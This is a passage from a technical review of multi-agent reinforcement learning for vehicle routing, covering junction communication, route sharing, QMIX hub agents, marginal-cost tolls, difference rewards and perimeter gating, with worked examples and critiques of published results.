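Here s_j is the list of marks from junction j, ω is a learned matrix that all junctions share, and a is a learned function that scores how relevant j's report is to junction i. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line adds up the weighted reports and applies a nonlinear function σ. The sums cover junction i itself and its direct neighbors.

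The agent's Q-network then receives the combined report and a short binary code for the vehicle's destination. The network estimates the remaining travel time for each exit, and the vehicle takes the exit with the lowest estimate.

Suppose a car at junction A is heading for a hospital to the northeast, and every junction lists its north exit first and its east exit second. Both of A's exits are clear, so A's marks are (0, 0). The northern neighbor, B, reports (1, 0) because the road north of B is jammed. The eastern neighbor, C, reports (0, 0). If the score is 1 for B's report and 0 for the other two, the weights are 0.58 for B and 0.21 each for A and C. If we leave out ω and σ, the combined report is (0.58, 0).

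With all roads clear, the Q-values might be −240 for north and −255 for east, so A would send the car north. With the combined report, they might be −290 and −260, so A would send the car east in response to a jam that has not yet reached any of A's own roads.

The formula has a weakness, however, because the combined report does not record which neighbor sent what. If C had reported the jammed north exit and B had reported clear roads, the result would again be (0.58, 0), and A would again send the car east, this time toward the jam. The reports may be even harder to interpret in real networks because, as Arasteh and colleagues mention, the same exit number can lead north at one junction and south at another.

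### What the reports added

Communication shortened trips only slightly. In the 2025 Toronto test, the average trip took 221.2 seconds with rerouting, 205.8 seconds with agents that did not communicate, and 201.5 seconds with agents that received neighbors' reports. The agents therefore saved about 15 of the 20 seconds without communicating, even though Arasteh and colleagues describe rerouting as an upper bound on what vehicles can achieve by reacting to traffic without coordination.

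Even the remaining 4.3 seconds may not be entirely due to the reports, because the communicating agents also had slightly larger Q-networks. Information from two junctions away did no better, at 202.8 seconds. Arasteh and colleagues suggest that this information may have been redundant or that repeated averaging made the junctions' reports too similar. The second explanation fits the weakness in the formula, since each round of averaging makes a jam's location less clear.

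The agents did learn to be selective. In one snapshot from the grid, the agent at a junction on a congested north-south road gave more weight to its quieter neighbors to the east and west. This skill may have been of little use in the tests, because trips were spread evenly over the network. Warnings from neighbors should matter more when one district fills up while others still have room, for example after a football match.

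Agents can also share traffic conditions through a separate signal for each road, which preserves information about where traffic is slow. *Resilient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Routing Control via Traffic Cost Fields* (2026) combines these signals with a single policy that all agents follow. On a simplified map of Shenzhen, this approach reduced average travel times and those of the slowest trips compared with shortest-path routing, at several levels of demand.

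### When everyone gets the same information

Sharing more information does not always help. In *Sharing diverse information gets driver agents to learn faster*, dos Santos and Bazzan (2021) simulated 752 learning cars on a 5-by-5 grid in SUMO. Unlike most vehicle agents, these cars chose their next road at each junction. An arriving car reported its travel time on the last road to a device at the junction, which stored recent reports and sent back expected travel times for the roads ahead. The car then used these times to update its Q-values.

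The cars learned much faster with this information, although cars without it eventually reached the same travel times. The researchers then let some messages get lost and, in a separate test, replaced the average of recent reports with a single value. The table shows the average trip time after 20,000 simulated seconds, when the cars with shared information had nearly finished learning.

| Information from the junction | Average trip |
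|---|---|
| None | 676 s |
| Average of recent times, every message arrives | 483 s |
| Same, 75% of messages arrive | 461 s |
| Same, 50% of messages arrive | 467 s |
| Same, 25% of messages arrive | 501 s |
| Most recent time only | 467 s |
| Highest time only | 472 s |
| Lowest time only | 538 s |

Losing a quarter or half of the messages shortened trips by 16 to 22 seconds. Dos Santos and Bazzan suggest that cars with different information make different choices, which spreads traffic more evenly. The differences are small, but this explanation is consistent with another result. When the device passed on only the lowest time anyone had reported, cars crowded onto the same roads.

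The averages cover only completed trips, so a car stuck in a jam would not have counted. Roads were only 20 to 30 percent full on average. The experiment shows that shared information can speed up learning and that identical information can cause mild herding, but it does not show how sharing information affects traffic near gridlock.

### Sharing plans instead of conditions

A report on current traffic leaves out the cars still on their way to a bottleneck. In the herding example, bridge CD takes 5 minutes to cross when clear and bridge AB takes 7. Each can carry 15 cars a minute, and 20 cars a minute need to cross. Suppose drivers now have to choose a bridge ten minutes before they reach it.

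With up-to-the-second reports of current conditions, every driver chooses CD until the queue there reaches 30 cars, which adds 2 minutes and makes the bridges equally slow. By then, 16 minutes after the first driver chose, 200 more cars are already on their way to CD, and the queue grows to 80 before the switch to AB has any effect. If drivers could see one another's plans, they would know after six minutes that 30 cars would be waiting when they arrived. From then on, 5 cars a minute would take AB and the queue at CD would never exceed 30. In a single lane, the queue would be about 210 meters long instead of 560, which could determine whether it blocks the junction behind it.

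*Smooth Traffic Flow with a Cooperative Car Navigation System* (Yamashita, Izumi and colleagues, 2005) proposed a system of this kind called route information sharing. Each participating car sends its position, destination and planned route to a server, which forecasts congestion and sends the forecast back. The cars then revise their routes, and the cycle repeats.

The forecast uses "passage weights". If a car's route has six roads left, the road it is on gets a weight of 6/6, the next one 5/6, and so on down to 1/6 for the last road. For a car with three roads left, the weights are 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3. A road that is third on the first car's route and first on the second's has a total weight of 4/6 + 3/3 = 5/3. The server combines these totals with current travel times. The weights are a rough substitute for arrival times, since they are based on which roads cars will use but not exactly when.

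*New Approach to Smooth Traffic Flow with Route Information Sharing* (Yamashita and Kurumatani, 2009) compares simulated drivers who share their routes with others who choose the shortest route or the fastest route in current traffic, on three types of road network. A fifth of all drivers always took the shortest route, while the proportion sharing their routes ranged from 0 to 80 percent. Drivers who shared their routes had substantially shorter trips than the others, and the average trip for all drivers became shorter as more of them joined.

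Drivers who share their plans still choose the route that is fastest for themselves. In the bridge example, 30 cars still wait at CD, because nobody takes the slower bridge until the queue has made both equally slow. Sending 5 cars a minute over AB from the start would prevent the queue, but the first drivers sent there would lose 2 minutes each. Herding is also still possible if many cars revise their routes at the same moment, because each relies on a forecast that the others' changes have just made outdated.

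Vehicles can also share plans without a central server. In *Anticipatory Vehicle Routing using Delegate Multi-Agent Systems*, Weyns, Holvoet and Helleboogh have each vehicle send out small software agents that explore alternative routes. Once the vehicle has chosen a route, more agents travel along it virtually and claim space on each stretch of road, which shows others the vehicle's planned route. The researchers called the results of a first prototype promising.

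### Reserving space on the road

A stricter system would make such claims binding. Each road would have a limited number of places for each period, and a vehicle could take a route only if it had reserved a place on every road along it. Reservations can stop a queue from forming, rather than only discouraging drivers from joining it as forecasts do.

In the fork example based on Israel and Sering's work, 30 cars a minute queue for a short road that lets out only one a minute, while a detour stays empty. If the short road accepted one reservation a minute, the other 29 cars each minute would take the detour. The short road would never fill, and all 900 cars would arrive within about 50 minutes instead of 15 hours.

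Real travel times vary, so a car that is late on one road may miss its place on the next and take up space reserved for another car. A workable system would have to leave some places unreserved to allow for delays. It would also have to hold cars at their starting points when no route had enough free places, so reservation would partly be a way of limiting how many cars enter the roads.

### How many vehicles must take part

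Yamashita and his co-authors did not identify a minimum share of participants, but a forecast based on few plans is bound to be incomplete. If one car in ten announces its route, the server counts only six of 60 approaching cars, unless it has the share and scales the number up.

For keeping a bottleneck clear, the required share depends on how overloaded it would otherwise be. Suppose D cars a minute want to use a road that can serve C, and the cars that don't take part all insist on using it. Those cars must fit through on their own, so the share p that takes part has to satisfy

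p ≥ 1 − C / D

At least a quarter of the cars must take part at the bridges, where C is 15 and D is 20, but about 97 percent must at the fork, where C is 1 and D is 30. If only 80 percent took part at the fork, the other 6 cars a minute would fill the ten-car road in two minutes, and the queue would then delay every car, including those with a reservation. The percentage needed in one simulated city is therefore a poor predictor of the percentage needed in another.

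### What false reports would do

A system that accepts every announced route without checking it is easy to mislead. Suppose someone sends false reports of 30 cars a minute heading for bridge CD. The forecast soon shows a long queue there, so all 20 real cars a minute choose AB, which can carry only 15 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting for AB while CD is almost empty, and whoever sent the reports can cross it in 5 minutes. False reservations would do similar harm by holding places that no car uses.

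False reports are therefore worse than missing ones. In the experiment by dos Santos and Bazzan, cars still performed well when half of the messages were lost, but trips became longer when every message was accurate yet selected to show the best case. As a safeguard, the server can compare forecasts with actual vehicle counts. If 1,800 cars were due at CD in an hour and almost none arrived, it should stop relying on the reports. This check works only after the first false forecasts have caused harm, so the system would also need to limit how many routes one sender can announce.

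### Training a few hubs together

Agents can also coordinate by training together, which requires less communication once they are on the road. Arasteh and colleagues used this approach for larger networks because training Adaptive Navigation on a Manhattan network with 320 junctions was infeasible.

Their hub method places agents at only four junctions, chosen to be central and well spread out. They also tried two, six and eight hubs, but four gave the best results on every network. When a vehicle comes near a hub, the agent there picks the vehicle's next hub. Shortest-path routing handles the route between hubs and the last leg to the destination. Each agent receives the traffic speed around its hub and the congestion on the outgoing roads. For each neighboring hub, it also receives the estimated travel time, the congestion there, and the distance from that hub to the destination.

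With one agent for every 80 junctions in Manhattan, this control is coarse. Cars driving between the same two hubs may still crowd onto the same streets.

The agents train with a version of QMIX, one of the algorithms that gave mixed results in the URB benchmark. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it works. Each agent k has its own Q-value, Q_k, based on what it can observe. During training, a "mixing network" combines these values into one total, Q_tot, which estimates the reward for the whole group. The total must obey

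∂Q_tot / ∂Q_k ≥ 0 for every agent k

The group's total value must not fall when any agent's value rises. The mixing network ensures this by using only zero or positive weights on its inputs. As a result, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the group also gets the highest total. After training, the agents can therefore act separately, without the mixing network.

Q-routing doesn't link a routing decision to the delays it causes other cars. Training on a group reward can provide that link, because the reward falls when a hub's choice slows traffic elsewhere, and the update can then lower the hub's estimate of that choice's value.

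### Decisions at different times

QMIX assumes that all agents act at the same moment, but vehicles reach hubs at different times. *Cooperative Path Planning with Asynchronous Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Rao and colleagues, 2024) points out that recording every vehicle at every time step makes training inefficient, because most of the records show vehicles that are still on their way and have nothing to decide.

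Yin and colleagues divide the network into regions, each with its own agent, and record decisions only in a form that avoids most of this repetition. Their agents consider requests that arrive together, so two cars reaching a junction at once need not get the same advice. A separate check removes choices that could lead a car in circles. In SUMO, the method produced shorter trips and higher throughput than both shortest-path routing and earlier learning methods.

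Arasteh and colleagues instead collect decisions in bundles, set to ten decisions and at most 100 simulated seconds. If a hub has made several decisions in a bundle, an attention formula weights them and averages their Q-values. The mixing network then combines the hubs' averages.

This step weakens the guarantee behind QMIX because the weights themselves depend on the Q-values. Suppose a hub has made two equally weighted decisions with values of −100 and −300, which average −200. If the second value improves to −280 but its weight rises to 0.7, the average falls to −226. The mixing rule ensures that the total does not fall when a hub's average rises, but the formula for the average does not ensure that it rises when a single decision gets better. It is unknown whether this happened in training.

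### What the mixing rule cannot represent

The rule also excludes some situations that matter in traffic. Suppose two hubs each send a group of cars over bridge AB or CD at the same time. The reward is 1 if the groups use different bridges and 0 otherwise.

| | Hub 2 chooses AB | Hub 2 chooses CD |
|---|---|---|
| Hub 1 chooses AB | 0 | 1 |
| Hub 1 chooses CD | 1 | 0 |

Hub 1's better choice depends on what hub 2 does. But under the mixing rule, if hub 1 gives AB a higher value than CD, the total value when hub 1 chooses AB must be at least as high as when it chooses CD, whatever hub 2 does. That is wrong when hub 2 also chooses AB, and ranking CD higher causes the same problem when hub 2 chooses CD.

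*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that QMIX learning from a table of this kind gives one of the two good combinations its correct value of 1 and each of the other three combinations a value of 1/3. This does no harm here, because the hubs still end up on different bridges.

The result is worse in another of their examples, in which two agents have three options each. The reward is 8 if both choose the first option, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. QMIX learns a value of −12 for every combination that includes the first option, so the agents avoid it and get 0 instead of 8. A traffic equivalent would be a jam that clears if two hubs divert cars at the same time but gets worse if only one does.

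To fix this, the researchers give more weight in training to combinations that QMIX underestimates or that appear best. They proved that this finds the best combination in an idealized setting. It also improved results in simulated games, but these did not include traffic.

Bundling may make the limitation worse for the hub method. Hubs that decide 90 seconds apart could in principle respond to each other, but the mixing network treats their decisions as one joint choice if both fall into the same bundle.

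### Results in heavy traffic

Arasteh and colleagues tested the hub method in normal traffic and with vehicles entering at a 50 percent higher rate. The table compares the average trip under the hub method and under shortest-path routing with rerouting.

| Network and traffic | Rerouting | Hub method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, normal | 225.3 s | 216.5 s | −3.9% |
| Toronto, heavy | 360.8 s | 303.5 s | −15.9% |
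| Manhattan, normal | 270.9 s | 261.7 s | −3.4% |
| Manhattan, heavy | 370.8 s | 318.4 s | −14.1% |
| Grid, normal | 134.2 s | 106.9 s | −20.3% |
| Grid, heavy | 143.6 s | 124.6 s | −13.2% |

On the two real road networks, the advantage was much larger in heavy traffic, when there was more congestion to avoid, but on the grid it shrank. The hub method can handle larger networks, but at some loss of speed. In normal traffic, its average trip was 7 percent longer than Adaptive Navigation's in Toronto and 10 percent longer on the grid. The heavy-traffic test did not include Adaptive Navigation.

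Arasteh and colleagues take the arrival of every vehicle under the hub method as evidence of its "ability to prevent system collapse under stress", but the results do not show that traffic would have collapsed without it. With rerouting, the extra traffic made the average trip 60 percent longer in Toronto and 37 percent longer in Manhattan, so traffic was slower but still moving. The shortest-path averages are all finite, which suggests that those vehicles arrived too, since Q-routing's failure in the earlier Toronto test was reported as an infinite travel time. This can't be confirmed without completion rates for the other methods.

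*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) distinguishes the quality of coordination, such as the average delay, from "liveness", which at an intersection means that every car eventually gets across. The hub method clearly improved quality. Every car also completed its trip in these runs, which is consistent with liveness but doesn't guarantee it at higher demand, and shortest-path routing may have achieved the same result.

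The 15.9 percent improvement in Toronto can't be credited to training together either, because the hub method also differs from rerouting in where its agents make decisions and what they observe. Comparing it with hub agents that learn separately would isolate the effect of joint training.

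## Coordination by rewards and tolls that count delay to others

The hub agents learned from one reward for the whole group. Another approach gives each agent its own reward but subtracts the delay its vehicle causes others. The economist Arthur Pigou suggested the same principle for people a century ago, as a charge.

### The marginal-cost charge

If x vehicles use a road and each needs ℓ(x) minutes, their combined travel time is x · ℓ(x). One more vehicle raises this total by

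d/dx [x · ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time, which its driver already considers. The second is the marginal cost, the delay the newcomer causes everyone else. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver the second term, so travel time plus toll equals the vehicle's full effect on total travel time.

In Pigou's two-road example, one road always takes an hour and the other takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it. The slope ℓ′ is 0 on the first road and 1 on the second, so the first has no toll and the second has a toll worth x hours. Travel time and toll on the second road together equal 2x hours, so drivers leave it until 2x = 1, the hour that the first road takes. Half the drivers then use each road, and the average trip falls from 60 to 45 minutes.

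The drivers are as selfish as before. Without tolls, their choices at equilibrium minimize Beckmann's sum of ∫ ℓ(z) dz over all roads. With the toll, each road's contribution becomes

∫₀^x [ℓ(z) + z · ℓ′(z)] dz = x · ℓ(x)

which is the total travel time on that road. Selfish choices therefore lead to the system optimum.

Drivers gain nothing from the toll unless they get the money back. *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls* (Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, 2018) uses a version with ten drivers, in which one road takes 10 minutes and the other takes one minute per driver on it. With the toll, five drivers spend 10 minutes on the first road, and the other five spend 5 minutes on the second and pay a toll worth 5. Each driver still bears a cost of 10, because the toll payments equal the 25 minutes saved in total. Refunding 2.5 to each driver would lower everyone's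 cost to 7.5.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that a vehicle delays only others on the same road, which is false when a queue spills back onto other roads. In the fork example, drivers queue for a short road that lets out one car a minute and ignore a 20-minute detour. Suppose the short road takes 1 minute when empty and 10 when full, and a toll on it equals the extra 9 minutes. Travel time plus toll is then 19 minutes, still less than the detour, so nobody diverts. Yet a car with 800 others behind it delays each of them by a minute. The toll leaves out this delay because most of the queue is on another road.

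The argument also assumes that drivers settle at an equilibrium, and a toll can make that harder. On the two identical roads in the multiplicative-weights model, the toll doubles the cost difference that agents react to. The best split is still half and half, but it is stable only while u, the learning rate times demand, is below 2, compared with 4 without the toll.

### Tolls that follow current traffic

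*Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) argues that exact marginal-cost tolls are infeasible in practice because setting them requires knowing future demand and how traffic would have flowed without each driver. It proposes delta-tolling, which charges b(t − T) on each road, where t is the current travel time, T is the travel time on the empty road, and b is a constant that the operator tunes.

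Delta-tolling equals marginal-cost tolling if every road has a delay curve of the form ℓ(x) = T + p · x^b with the same exponent b, since then

x · ℓ′(x) = b · p · x^b = b · (ℓ(x) − T)

With b = 4, a road that takes 5 minutes when empty and 7 minutes now has a toll worth 8 minutes.

Tolls need to change with traffic even in very simple networks. Sharon and colleagues extend Pigou's example with a second destination, which drivers can reach in half an hour by the road that never slows down. The best toll on the other road is then between 15 and 30 minutes, depending on how many drivers go to each destination.

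But a toll that reacts instantly can cause herding, because an empty road is then not only fast but also free. Tolls would also spike whenever a traffic light turned red. Delta-tolling therefore changes each toll τ gradually:

τ ← R · b(t − T) + (1 − R) · τ

A small R smooths out the swings but makes tolls slow to respond to a real jam.

In two traffic simulators, delta-tolling cut the average travel time by up to 32 percent. In an earlier study, Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2016) reported cuts of up to 35 percent compared with no tolls, and up to 17 percent compared with the best existing scheme. They found that tolls that are provably optimal in theory may not be optimal in a detailed simulation. All three percentages are best cases, so they don't show what a typical city would gain.

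### Tolls for learning agents

Ramos and colleagues adapt the formula to agents that learn routes by Q-learning. After each trip, an agent computes the toll from its own travel time and the travel time on the empty route, then subtracts both the time and the toll from its reward. This calculation does not require the number of other vehicles on the road.

Charging afterwards makes the toll match the delay actually caused. Suppose the number of drivers on the second road in the ten-driver example changes from day to day:

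| Day | Drivers on the second road | Toll based on the day before | Toll computed after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

On day 3 the split is optimal, but a toll based on the day before charges drivers for twice the delay they cause. If drivers are charged afterwards instead, nobody knows the price in advance. Learning agents can account for this in their Q-values, but people may object to a bill they could not foresee.

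The researchers tested the method on 13 networks for 10,000 simulated days, using formulas instead of simulating the movement of vehicles. On their measure of closeness to the system optimum, agents with tolls averaged 99.96 percent and agents without them 89.7 percent. However, eleven of the networks were extensions of Braess's network, in which selfish choices do unusual harm. On the largest network, a model of Sioux Falls with 360,600 drivers, the toll raised the score only from 98.7 to 99.5 percent.

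Ramos and colleagues also offer a proof that the agents converge to the optimum, but it appears to have a gap. The proof assumes that agents try every route infinitely often, although their exploration rate shrinks by a constant factor each day. With a factor of 0.99, an agent explores about 99 times, however long the simulation runs. The learning rate shrinks in the same way, which is too fast for the convergence theorem of Krichene and colleagues to apply.

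### Scoring the network with and without one agent

A difference reward does not require a delay formula for each road. It compares the whole network with and without the agent:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is what all the agents did, z₋ᵢ is the same situation with agent i removed, and G is the network's score, such as the negative of total travel time. In *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, Tumer and Wolpert (1999) applied the idea to data networks. They called it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him.

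Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give a short proof that any choice by agent i that raises its reward D_i raises G by the same amount. This holds because the second term of D_i describes a network without agent i, so it does not depend on what that agent does. Rewarding every agent with G itself would also have this property, but G changes with everyone's choices, so an agent in a large network can hardly detect its own effect. Subtracting the second term removes much of the variation caused by other agents.

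Their version of Braess's network shows how the difference reward changes a traveler's decision. Six travelers, two on each of three routes, are at equilibrium, each with a delay of 92. If one moves from the middle route to an outer one, its delay rises to 93, so a selfish traveler stays. But the move reduces the other five travelers' total delay by 29. The difference reward counts both effects, a net improvement of 28, so under it the traveler switches.

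If G measures total travel time, a vehicle's difference reward is minus the sum of its own travel time and the delay it causes others. That sum is the same cost the vehicle would face under a marginal-cost toll, except that the sum includes delay anywhere in the network. At the fork, it would include the 800 minutes that the toll on the short road leaves out.

In Wolpert and Tumer's data networks, shortest-path routing cost up to 32 percent more per packet than agents with such rewards, even though those agents had only rough estimates of the costs. In *Agent Reward Shaping for Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Tumer and Agogino (2006) tried the approach on drivers' choices of departure time and route. Agents with these rewards achieved 93 to 96 percent of the best possible performance, while selfish agents achieved 48 to 72 percent. Agents rewarded for the performance of the whole system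 achieved 63 to 68 percent, barely better than the 62 to 64 percent from random choice, which fits the argument about noise.

Ramos and colleagues also ran difference rewards on their 13 networks and got almost the same result as with tolls. Where the delay formula is correct, the toll is more practical because a vehicle can compute it alone, while a difference reward requires knowledge of the whole network. Proper and Tumer, in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, make difference rewards easier to compute by training a model to predict the network's score and using it to estimate what the score would be if an agent were absent. They tested this on two air traffic control problems.

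### Faster learning on a two-route network

In a 2025 study, Psarou and colleagues added a reward based on delay to others to help self-driving cars learn. They used the two-route network where cars on the shorter route must give way, with 12 human drivers and 10 self-driving cars. Every car takes the shorter route in both the equilibrium and the optimum of this network, so the added reward could only make the best route easier to find.

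For each self-driving car, the researchers reran the simulated day without that car and recorded how every other trip changed. The results form a marginal cost matrix, with one entry for each pair of vehicles. In one example, a car on the longer route delayed a car on the shorter one by 21 seconds. Another car delayed the same car by 9.6 seconds despite setting off later.

The reward passes each of these delays through the function tanh, which levels off at 1, so a delay of 3 seconds counts almost as much as one of 3 minutes. In most of the experiments, the researchers multiplied the sum of the results by 200. Delaying a single vehicle by a few seconds then reduces an agent's reward as much as 200 seconds of its own travel time, more than three times the length of an average trip.

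With this strong signal, the cars came close to the best pattern after about 100 simulated days under two of the three algorithms tested. In simulations of the same trips without random variation, the self-driving cars' average trip fell from 62–66 seconds under selfish rewards to 58–59 seconds, and the human drivers' fell from 64–70 to 51–52. Counting only the delay to other self-driving cars worked about equally well.

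Psarou and colleagues argue that the added reward leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They checked all 1,024 combinations of routes and found the same single equilibrium as with selfish rewards. Their general argument assumes that a switch that shortens a car's own trip also reduces delay to others. This assumption fails in Pigou's example, where a driver who moves to the faster road slows everyone on it. In the version published in 2026, Psarou and colleagues say that equilibrium and optimum rarely coincide in complex systems.

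They don't coincide in St. Arnoult, where the researchers ran a second test with 111 vehicles, 10 of them self-driving. After 300 days of learning, the added reward cut the combined travel time of all vehicles from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance, since the selfish result alone had a standard deviation of about 16 seconds. The self-driving cars together saved 7.2 seconds, of which a single car saved 7.1.

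### Ingolstadt and Provins

The October 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues is a much larger test. The reward of self-driving car i is

r_i = −e_i − β · m_i

where e_i is its own travel time and m_i is the total time that the other vehicles lose because it is on the road. The weight β sets how much this delay counts. This time the researchers did not use tanh.

The Ingolstadt simulation had 1,035 vehicles and the Provins simulation 523. Each began with 300 simulated days of human drivers only, followed by 10,000 days of learning, equivalent to 40 years of commuting, and 100 days of testing. The cars learned independently with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a route more likely after it earns a high reward. The results are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

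The table shows results for Ingolstadt with 40 percent self-driving cars. Plus signs mean faster trips than before the self-driving cars arrived.

| Cars rewarded for sparing others | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish, β = 0) | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All self-driving cars, β = 0.1 | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| The 40% with the most impact, β = 0.1 | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
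| The 10% with the most impact, β = 0.1 | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| A random 10%, β = 0.1 | −1.60% | +3.75% | +0.54% |

Even the selfish cars made traffic slightly faster overall, whereas every learning algorithm in the URB benchmark had made it slower. The selfish cars did this at the expense of human drivers, and the social reward reduced that harm by about a third.

The researchers also conclude that self-driving cars are better off when they act socially. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that human drivers benefit. In Ingolstadt, self-driving cars gained 0.05 percentage points, but their results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. Human drivers gained 0.6 points, about three times the variation in their results between runs.

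Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but hurt the self-driving cars by 1.3 points, so traffic as a whole did slightly worse than with selfish cars. Overall travel times also got worse at β = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and β = 1 in Provins. This is surprising because in theory β = 1 is the exact marginal cost and should give the lowest total travel time.

Noise is one possible explanation. Removing a car from a detailed simulation changes small interactions all over the network. If each of the other 1,034 trips shifts at random by about 5 seconds, their sum typically shifts by about 160 seconds. This adds about 16 seconds of noise to the reward at β = 0.1 and 160 seconds at β = 1, and the larger amount could easily hide the difference between two routes. Larger rewards can also make agents that learn at the same time overreact to one another.

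### The cost of the extra simulations

Each self-driving car needs its own rerun of every training day. With about 414 cars and 10,000 days, Ingolstadt required 4.14 million extra simulations. If each took 10 seconds, running them all on one processor would take more than 15 months, although many can run in parallel.

To reduce this computation, Psarou and colleagues computed marginal costs only for the cars with the most impact. To find these cars, they sampled 800,000 combinations of route choices and calculated the average total travel time for each route each car could take. A car has a high impact if these averages differ widely. Rewarding the top 40 percent of cars kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers and required 2.46 million simulations, including the sampling.

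Even a method that needed less computation would work only in simulation, because nobody can rerun a real morning's traffic with one car removed. A company would have to train its cars on a model of the city, and the model's delays might not match the real ones. Delta-tolling avoids this problem because it needs only measured travel times.

### The temptation to defect

When only the 10 percent of cars with the most impact received the social reward, their trips became 0.18 percent slower, while the selfish self-driving cars' trips became 4.21 percent faster. Part of this gap may exist because high-impact cars have few good routes. The gap was much smaller when a random 10 percent received the reward, with trips 3.45 percent faster for those cars and 3.78 percent faster for the selfish ones. But in every mixed group, the socially rewarded cars did worse than the selfish ones.

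An owner who could set β to zero for one car would therefore be tempted to do so. An earlier study of departure times, *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008), acknowledges that its method does not stop a driver from gaining by ignoring the agent's advice. A toll has an advantage because it makes the selfish choice expensive. A social reward exists only in the car's software, so a city that relied on it would have to inspect that software or test how the cars behave.

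### Who bears the cost

At Pigou's optimum, half the drivers travel for an hour and the other half for 30 minutes. If software assigns the roads, drivers can take turns and average 45 minutes each. A toll lets drivers choose, but those who can't afford it always take the slow road.

Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that ordinary marginal-cost tolls lose their guarantee when drivers value money differently. In their model, a driver's cost is (1 − η) · time + η · toll, where a higher η means caring more about money. They set each driver's toll to

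toll = (marginal cost + η · time) / η

which makes the driver's cost equal to time plus marginal cost, whatever η is. For a 5-minute trip that delays others by 5 minutes, the toll is 25 if η = 0.25 and about 12 if η = 0.75. Two drivers who cause the same delay can therefore pay very different amounts, which abandons the 2018 paper's definition of fairness as paying exactly for the delay one causes. Drivers also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care about money, so the system checks their choices against their reported preferences and penalizes those who seem to have lied.

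The 2020 method refunds tolls equally among drivers with the same origin and destination. This works well when many drivers share a route's endpoints, but a driver who shares them with no one gets back the refunded share of their own toll, so a full refund would cancel the toll's effect. The Provins simulation has 517 origin-destination pairs for 523 vehicles, so this would apply to almost every driver. Pooling refunds across the city would solve that problem, but drivers on uncongested routes would then profit from tolls paid elsewhere.

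### When traffic has locked

Ramos and colleagues (2018) assume that every driver reaches the destination, and neither marginal-cost study by Psarou and colleagues reports completion rates. If an experimenter counts a stranded vehicle's travel time as lasting until the end of the run, a car's marginal cost will probably be either close to zero or very large.

If the simulator removes any one of the 56 cars locked around a city block and repeats the morning, a car from the queues outside takes its place and the loop still locks. Each car's marginal cost, the delay it adds for others, is therefore near zero, so none of their agents has a reason to choose differently next time, even though the cars together stopped the traffic.

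At slightly lower demand, adding a single car can lock the loop. If 600 vehicles then stand still until the run ends at 2,000 seconds instead of arriving after 300, that car's marginal cost is 1,020,000 seconds. Even at β = 0.1, the penalty is 340 times the car's normal trip time, and every other car whose removal would have kept the loop open receives the same penalty. One such day could distort an agent's estimates for a long time. The tanh function from the 2025 study would prevent this, but only by treating a stranded vehicle like one that waited 3 seconds, so agents could not learn that gridlock is worse than a short delay.

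The departure-time study by Tumer and colleagues offers the closest evidence on heavily overloaded traffic. It simulated 1,000 drivers using one road, from which up to 250 could exit in each time slot. When more than 250 were on the road, fewer could exit: only 205 got out when there were 300, and about 91 when there were 500. Agents with difference rewards still came close to the best result, while selfish agents crowded into the most popular slots.

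The formula for this road also shows that the signal weakens as the road becomes more overloaded. With 300 drivers on the road, removing one raises the number who get out in that slot by about 0.8. With 1,000 drivers, only about 12 get out, and removing one raises that number by 0.05. Agents can therefore learn a lot from days when the road is slightly overloaded, but very little once it has almost stopped.

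These agents could also avoid the jam by leaving at another time. A routing agent whose vehicle must leave now cannot, and if every route is nearly full, it will lengthen a queue whichever route it chooses.

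## Limiting entry and steering part of the traffic centrally

When every route through a district is nearly full, rerouting helps little, and the remaining option is to keep some vehicles out for a while. In the earlier example of Daganzo's model, the district completes the most trips, 6,000 an hour, with 2,000 vehicles inside. As more vehicles enter, the trip rate falls steadily, reaching zero at 8,000 vehicles.

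Suppose the district starts with 2,000 vehicles and 7,000 more arrive each hour. It gridlocks after 117 minutes, having completed about 7,600 trips. Better routing could raise the peak rate of completed trips somewhat by spreading vehicles more evenly across the streets, but as long as more vehicles enter than finish, the number inside grows and the completion rate falls.

If signals at the boundary admit only 6,000 vehicles an hour, the district completes about 11,700 trips in the same time, and about 1,950 vehicles are left waiting outside. Including those inside, fewer than 4,000 vehicles have yet to finish their trips, compared with 8,000 in the locked district. The outside queue clears in about an hour once arrivals drop to 4,000 an hour.

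### The feedback rule

Traffic engineers call this perimeter control, or gating. Detectors estimate the number of vehicles inside, a controller compares it with the number at which the macroscopic fundamental diagram peaks, and traffic lights on the way in give less green time when the district is too full. *Exploiting the fundamental diagram of urban networks for feedback-based gating* (Keyvan-Ekbatani, Kouvelas and colleagues, 2012) introduced a simple feedback version. Keyvan-Ekbatani, Papageorgiou and Knoop (2014), in a paper on gates set back from the district's border, write the rule as

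q(k) = q(k−1) − K_P · [n(k) − n(k−1)] + K_I · [n* − n(k)]

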